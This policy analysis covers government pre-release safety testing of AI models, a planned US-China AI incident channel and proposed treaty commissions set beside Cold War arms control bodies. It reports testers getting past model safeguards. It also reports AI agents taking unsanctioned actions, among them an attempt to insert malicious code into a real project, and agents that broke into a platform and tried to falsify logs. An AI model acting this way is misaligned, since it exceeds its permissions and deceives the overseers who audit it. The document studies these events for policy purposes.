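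Readers can compare scores within each test but also need to know that they cannot compare them between the two. The December test compared o1 with the same four models that the institutes had used in November. Yet the best score among those four rose from 36% to 46% on the British hacking tasks and fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning tasks. Either the institutes changed their set-up or they did not run every model on every task.

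Neither o1 nor Claude was a dramatic advance. Overall, o1 did about as well as the comparison models, although it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them had. In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most kinds of question, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. These biology findings are all American, because the British institute did not publish its own for either model.

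The version of o1 that the institutes tested also differed slightly from the public release. It lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and it had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other American agencies helped with the evaluation, and few private testers could get such help.

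The least welcome result was that both institutes got past Claude's safeguards, the American one in most cases with methods that were already public, and the British one routinely. NIST noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other systems. Unlike the Network, the institutes published the weakness under the model's name. But customers had already been using the model for four weeks when they did, and NIST's summary mentions no change that Anthropic made in response.

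### Flaws that developers fixed

Better evidence of changed behaviour comes from 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that the American institute, by then called CAISI, had found a way to get past ChatGPT Agent's security protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

OpenAI could fix the security flaws that day only because CAISI had told it about them. Its own staff or an outside researcher might well have found them later, in which case CAISI's report only led to an earlier fix. Fixing a security flaw earlier still matters a great deal, because attackers are looking for it too.

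BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that from May British testers probed the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They worked to a weekly schedule and had tools unavailable to the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary consultations that grew into access to models at several stages of development. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that testers also received internal security information and early versions of safeguards, and that their findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences.

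These accounts come mostly from the companies, which had an interest in looking responsive. The repairs also demanded less of the companies than delaying a product would have. It is also unclear how much the agreement between the two governments contributed. OpenAI credited CAISI with the ChatGPT Agent finding, and an American agency can test an American company's products without an agreement with another government. The British work is more clearly international, since a foreign government's staff examined products before release, but that access depends on Britain's own voluntary agreements with developers.

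The findings published in 2026 are also Britain's own. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that UK AISI had about 100 staff and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, said of the companies, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." However, the institute has no regulatory power, does not learn how companies train their leading models, and keeps much of its research private. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a company leaves a flaw unfixed.

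In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister neither disputed the account nor agreed to the power. She said the government had used what it learned to advise British companies and regulators on protecting themselves. By her account, then, the findings changed what the government did, but the debate does not establish whether Anthropic also fixed some of the flaws before launch.

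iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes 122 test runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human developer rejected it. The institute found no real-world harm.

Ticong reports that Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour and failures in security controls had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. Anthropic therefore changed its conduct after an unwelcome report from a foreign government, although the changes were part of a larger review of Claude tests that had reached real systems. The testers were partly responsible too, because they had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the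 developers' filters. It is also a little worrying that Anthropic responded partly by reducing outside testing, at least for a time.

### Permission from companies and from Washington

CAISI's mandate changed when it dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), in a later update, says the mission now puts more emphasis on American leadership in standards, national security and innovation. Testing continued, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May 2026 that CAISI had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI. But an institute that exists partly to keep America ahead has less reason to insist that foreigners get early access.

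CAISI is also much smaller than UK AISI, although the AI companies are in the United States. The New York Times put UK AISI's government funding at £360 million, apparently over several years, and CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million.

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. The stated fear was that the models could be used in cyberattacks and by the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had received no specific details but understood that officials believed there was a way around the safeguards. Anthropic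 could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the controls were lifted on 30 June.

British testers had finished their pre-release tests before the order came, but it made no obvious exception for them. The minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with Washington, but did not say whether UK AISI had kept any access. Its staff were running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any interruption lasted a few weeks at most. But one peer said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, and a foreign institute could lose access to a model just as quickly in the middle of a test.

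The next interruption did affect testing before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The company said only a set of American organisations had the model. Ticong points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction, so the restriction alone does not explain the refusal. The refusal came weeks after UK AISI's report on Mythos 5. There is no evidence that the two are connected, but a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has to consider whether its reports could affect its access.

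Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico story cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official wanted time to secure US systems first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Perhaps American agencies had already finished testing that model, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested.

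The US government relented in October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of American policy and cites a report that Narayan had lobbied for it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him cautioning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

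Such changes are hard to follow from outside. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January Narayan declined to give a running commentary on which models the institute was testing. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

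### Allies and rivals

Supporters can fairly call joint testing the clearest example so far of AI safety coordination working in practice. Government testers examined unreleased models, named the models when publishing their weaknesses, and found flaws that developers then fixed, in one case within a day. The Network's joint exercises have produced nothing comparable.

Sceptics reply that the arrangement is weak evidence of what the United States and China would do, because Britain and the United States are close allies and the companies take part by choice. This is mostly right. Britain has no major AI developer, so an American company loses little to a competitor by giving British officials access to its models. This is also why access goes only one way. Rivals would each have to open their own models to the other, which the British and American arrangement has never required. If Washington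 wanted to secure its own systems before showing a model to Britain, it would be very unlikely to show that model to China.

The methods might still be useful between rivals. British testers found serious flaws without learning how the companies had trained their models, so a developer can undergo a meaningful test while keeping some of its most valuable secrets. Rivals could also exchange testing methods without exchanging models. But the July runs, with the filters off, were designed to measure what the models could do in an attack, which a rival's intelligence service would want to know.

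## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI risk and set up an incident channel for warning each other when an unreleased model escapes control. A government may want to give a rival such a warning even if it refuses to show that rival its unreleased models. Joint tests so far have involved only allies and partners, so the channel is better evidence than those tests of what the two leading AI powers will do together. By early December neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work or when it would start.

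### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and more than two years passed before the next session. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, cites the Geneva talks as a foundation for the permanent dialogue he would like to see. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat now at the research group GovAI, writes that earlier US-China dialogues turned into sessions for airing grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

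In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the statement didn't commit it to anything new. The statement was more of a change for China, which says much less about its nuclear forces, but outsiders can't check whether China changed anything in practice.

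Donald Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Kimmel writes that they announced it then, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they did not formalise it.

The next official session was on 20 September 2026 in New York, where the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, talked for about eight hours, mostly about trade. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese side confirmed only that the two had talked about AI. A commentator in Phoenix's *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤"暖场"* (2026) thought this was typical, since Washington likes to publicize specific results and Beijing prefers to state only principles until the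 details are firm. The commentator also said the Americans had kept export controls on chips off the dialogue's agenda.

Both governments announced the agreement after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further round in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) relays a White House version with the same three elements. The most obvious difference is that Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese statements say "artificial intelligence". China's commerce ministry, quoted by Global Times, places the dialogue within the existing trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge.

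The Chinese side also wanted specifics. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had run short in September and the details would have to wait until November. According to the account's article, carried by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides needed to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item is stricter than anything in the official announcements.

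### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The agreement he described covers much more than nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements include it. In Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets beside Bessent's, Xi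 said that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether human involvement, as Bessent means it, requires somebody to confirm each strike or only a commander to approve the operation.

Both governments put the nuclear statement on record in 2024. The Shenzhen understanding covers more, but the evidence for it is one official's television interview. Trump's position is also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports him saying that he and Xi both want regulations, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

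It is unclear whether the November round took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but cited no official for the date. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round only as due in November. There appears to be no English or Chinese news report that it took place or was postponed.

The Chinese commerce ministry announced no AI meeting, which is weak evidence that the round slipped. The ministry does publicise meetings of this kind. When a new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the ministry announced it the following day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. But the two governments may have met quietly. They may also have counted the leaders' meeting as the round, since Bessent had said in September that he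 expected the AI talks to resume in Shenzhen, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

### What a working channel needs

Two governments that announce they will warn each other still have to do most of the work of setting up a channel. The table lists six things a channel needs and what the two governments had made public about each by early December.

| Requirement | Why it matters | What was public |
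|---|---|---|
| A threshold for alerts | Officials must know which incidents to report without a debate | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Named staff on duty | Somebody must answer at night and at weekends | The leaders of the dialogue, but nobody for the channel |
| A format | The receiver must be able to read and act on the message quickly | Nothing |
| A duty to reply | The sender must know that the message arrived | Nothing |
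| Drills | Faults should show up before a crisis | Nothing |
| A rule for incidents inside private companies | Governments cannot pass on what they have not heard | Nothing specific to the channel |

Analysts broadly agree on what the channel would need. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home before they could agree on when to tell each other, and that they would probably need technical staff to do it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did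 not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Some of this may exist in secret, and a duty officer's telephone number doesn't need to be public. Rules for companies do, because a company can't obey a rule it has never seen. Existing laws cover only part of the problem. California's 2025 law on frontier developers gave them 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is too slow for a warning. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious ones within an hour, but these reports would cover trouble on Chinese networks and wouldn't alert Beijing when a Chinese model had caused trouble abroad.

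### One incident, from start to finish

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets onto the open internet and breaks into the booking system of a group of Chinese hospitals. It is Friday evening in Washington and Saturday morning in Beijing.

The company first has to notice the intrusion, and the agent may have made this difficult. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. If engineers find the intrusion, they may see an internet address without realising that it belongs to a hospital, or that the hospital is in China.

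Then the company has to tell Washington, though its lawyers may prefer to investigate first. Even Australia, a US ally, did not hear until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health portals in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Next, American officials must decide whether the incident meets the threshold for an alert. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Under that threshold, they would send the alert at once. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, they might wait until the booking system failed, and by then the Chinese police would already be looking for the attacker.

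Somebody must then make the call, but the Treasury and a vice premier who handles trade run the dialogue, and neither office would normally deal with a cyberattack on a Saturday. Investigators in Beijing can see that the attack came from American servers, but they might not know that the vice premier's staff have a message about it.

Beijing would also need a reason to believe the message, because the United States would say "This was an accident" even if it had attacked on purpose. Logs would help prove the claim, but they could also reveal what the model can do and how the company guards it. Triolo says the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If Beijing does not reply, Washington won't know whether Chinese officials believed the message, distrusted it or never read it.

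Long chains like this fail easily. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of working in time, and the steps were independent, a warning would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If each step had a 95% chance, it would succeed about 77% of the time. Drills are the obvious way to make each step more reliable, because most of these faults are simple ones that a rehearsal would expose.

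### Lines that people used, and one that went unanswered

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the usual model for such a channel. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. It was a teleprinter, not a telephone, and each side wrote in its own language. The memorandum required each government to keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require a reply. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so they would soon notice a broken cable or an unstaffed terminal.

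Leaders first used the Moscow-Washington hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin contacted Lyndon Johnson at the start of the Arab-Israeli war. They exchanged about twenty messages in a week. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. The message may have kept Soviet commanders from misreading the flight, though nobody can prove it. An AI incident channel should carry similar messages, so that each government can tell the other when an alarming event is not directed at it.

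The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The navies reported incidents through naval attachés, and officers met each year to review the complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, though better relations in the 1970s probably account for some of the decline. Some incidents still occurred, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

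China and the United States do meet for similar maritime consultations. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for 2027.

The Defense Telephone Link, which the two defence ministries opened in 2008, has a much worse record. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to use it to call his Chinese counterpart, but Kimmel says the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for one. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, summarising a South China Morning Post report, says Beijing had suspended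 the hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

The difference was in politics rather than equipment. The Moscow link and the naval talks were routine, so using them was not a political decision, and specialists did much of the work. But the Defense Telephone Link depended on a senior official choosing to take a call. In 1999, 2022 and 2023, Beijing was also angry about something the Americans had done, and refusing contact was a way to show it. If an American AI model damaged a Chinese hospital, Beijing would be angry again, and the AI channel might fail in the kind of incident it is meant to handle.

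In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi each pledged that their government would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The pledge had no inspectors, so it tests whether a promise alone can change behaviour. The best evidence that China held back is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security firm FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China and found a steep fall in intrusions. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye linked it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military and American pressure, such as criminal charges against five Chinese officers.

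Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge what a hacker intended. By late 2018 American officials were saying openly that China had broken it, and prosecutors had charged two men with stealing companies' secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied this. Most likely, American pressure reduced the theft for a few years and the pledge added a little to a decline already under way. The pledge included no agreed way to settle an accusation, whereas naval officers could at least compare accounts of where two ships had been.

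### What former officials expect

In September 2026, before the Washington summit, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from AI safety or Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts). Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on how likely official talks were to make meaningful progress and how much progress would reduce serious risks from advanced AI.

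The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could happen. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility with value: the risk that AI helps somebody build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel says the first three did well because experts can discuss these threats technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. He would start with a working group that shares information neither government would lose much by disclosing, then make it more ambitious later.

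The ranking of topics means little with so few participants. If one of the seven officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, enough to push a borderline topic over the halfway mark. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, and the official group was entirely American, so the poll can't show what Beijing would accept. The gap between the groups is more believable than the ranking because it appears on nearly every topic, but it too may reflect whom Kimmel knows. The former officials have watched dialogues fail, which could make them better judges or just wearier.

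### Who could speak for each side

If the talks became technical, each government would need an organization that could say with authority what a model did and how dangerous it was. The American candidate is CAISI, which has testing agreements with the main American developers but a small budget. It is part of the Commerce Department, while the Treasury runs the dialogue.

China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Several members test models, and the association gives foreigners somebody to talk to. But it has no obvious power to require a Chinese company to hand over its logs, or to make commitments on behalf of the police and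 security ministries that would handle an incident.

Bishop wants the dialogue to include those ministries and the Chinese military, because civilian regulators alone could not deal with the worst risks. He doubts that his proposal, which he drafted with an AI model, is politically feasible. Kimmel writes that both governments are still in the early stages of working out their positions and recruiting experts. Neither has publicly named an evaluator to represent it in the dialogue.

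### Why both might settle for talk

Kimmel lists three reasons either government might be content with a dialogue that produces nothing: to add an item to a thin list of summit results, to look like a responsible power, and to delay anything binding. American hawks add that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which is what China wants in some fields. Beijing may see proposed limits as a covert way to contain it, and while it is behind, it is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires.

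Washington also has reasons to avoid results. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

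Those who think narrow cooperation is feasible accept most of this. Sun argues that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents. Kimmel grants that the hawks have fair points about weak enforcement of past promises, but he would leave export controls to the economic talks, give up on censorship, and work on the remaining issues. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows, but he still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

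This reply is persuasive about warnings. Neither country gains from letting the other mistake an accident for an attack, so on warnings the two are probably in a trust dilemma. Most of the reply's supporters do not claim that it extends to slowing development. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily within reach but would change little about the competition. If he is right about how easy it is, the two countries have less excuse for having neither published a threshold nor held a drill.

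Attaching the dialogue to the trade talks could help it, because Bessent and He meet often and have the authority to make decisions, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could then stop the AI work as well. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Talks on military communication are also moving slowly. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two armed forces discussed crisis communication in early November but had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

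## Proposed commissions to oversee limits on AI, and the arms control commissions

The main treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons came with joint commissions, but AI has no such commission. The official talks between the United States and China involve no verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, so a commission would have nothing to oversee. But two groups of researchers have designed agreements that would need one, and the arms control commissions are the best available evidence of how well it might work.

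### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario that runs to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would lead a Consortium that other governments would join later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes these later members as observers with hardly any vote. They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, each country, rather than the Consortium, would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what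 the others were doing.

Tracking would start with the supply of chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check that they did. Investigators would also use the manufacturers' customer records to trace chips already sold, and the project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. All of these would go to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country would check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Astral Codex Ten says this equipment would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

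Once the monitoring worked, companies would train new models under a capability ceiling that both countries raised at the same time and by the same amount. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms so that researchers anywhere could spot dangerous ones. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at models about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on making superintelligence safe.

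If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had built under it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to arrange this. Each country could give its rival a kill switch, or America could build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's soil.

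### The Scher agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a much longer halt, potentially lasting decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Their proposed agreement, first published in November 2025 and later revised, would put the United States and China on an Executive Council that could add other powerful states. A technical body would administer the restrictions and carry out inspections.

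The limits would apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover training runs of a size already used for well-known models when the proposal appeared. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

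Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. By this rough calculation, they would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days but need about five years to reach the upper one. Anyone who wanted to train a banned model would have to link many such clusters together or build a large one in secret.

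Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. *Article VII*, from a related draft treaty, lists tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and a check in which inspectors rerun a declared job on their own machines to see whether they get the same result.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model that would have needed the upper threshold at the start (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and the limits would restrict very little. To enforce the research restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would rely on whistleblowers and spies. They estimate that thousands or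 tens of thousands of people are able to do this research.

A suspected breach would lead first to diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, governments could disrupt the project by "other means", which the paper does not specify.

### How two rivals would settle a dispute

Both designs cover chip monitoring in far more detail than dispute resolution. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, highlights an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban.

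The critique objects that an agreement is supposed to reduce what governments settle by force, yet Plan A offers no step between a phone call and the destruction of data centres. It adds that a government would want to know the procedure before it gave a rival power over its economy. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better one. He added that even muddling through would be better than the present situation if everybody could see what everybody else was doing.

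The Executive Council would probably have the same difficulty, because a body with two founding members has no natural tie-breaker. The arms control commissions had no natural tie-breaker either.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Neither agreement allowed inspections. Each country watched the other with its own satellites and other equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it.

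Satellite pictures often need explaining, so the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission. The United States and the Soviet Union each appointed a commissioner and a deputy. They met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept the proceedings secret unless both sides agreed to publish. The commission could not vote or issue rulings. One side described an activity it had seen, and the other explained it, stopped it or refused to do either.

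During the 1970s this worked fairly well. In 1973 American analysts saw new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design and feared that they were for extra missiles. The Soviets said they were underground launch-control centres, and the Americans accepted this after further talks and intelligence. In 1975 the Americans complained that the Soviets seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the treaty prohibited. The activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the commission agreed on a definition of such testing.

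The Soviets also complained that the US Air Force was covering its Minuteman silos with large shelters during building work, which stopped Soviet satellites from seeing underneath. In 1977 the Americans cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The clearest case of changed behaviour came in 1976, when the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed not to begin sea trials of any more submarines carrying the replacement missiles until the dismantling was finished, and they kept to the agreement.

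None of these concessions required giving up much. The radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States discovered by satellite in 1983, was a harder case. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because one in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres inside the border and faced across Siberia. When the Americans raised it in the commission, the Soviets said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

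The discussion got no further. By 1984 the Reagan administration was publishing its accusations, and construction went on until 1987, when the Soviet government suspended it and let a group of American congressmen tour the site. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to take it down. The commission had little to do with that decision. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations by then, and the US government had made clear that the radar stood in the way of the next arms treaty.

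The Americans had found the radar, and the rule was about as clear as such rules get. An AI commission with perfect detection could still end up in the same position, with one side stating a violation and the other denying it for six years. It would also start from a weaker position, since Plan A has no text as definite as the radar rule.

### New START's commission and its inspectors

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission resembled the earlier one, with confidential meetings at least twice a year and no power to overrule either member. It could adjust practical procedures without sending the treaty back for ratification, as long as the changes did not affect the parties' basic rights and duties.

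This commission had much better information. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered to protect their design. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. The two governments exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, usually within days. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, and the commission had met 19 times.

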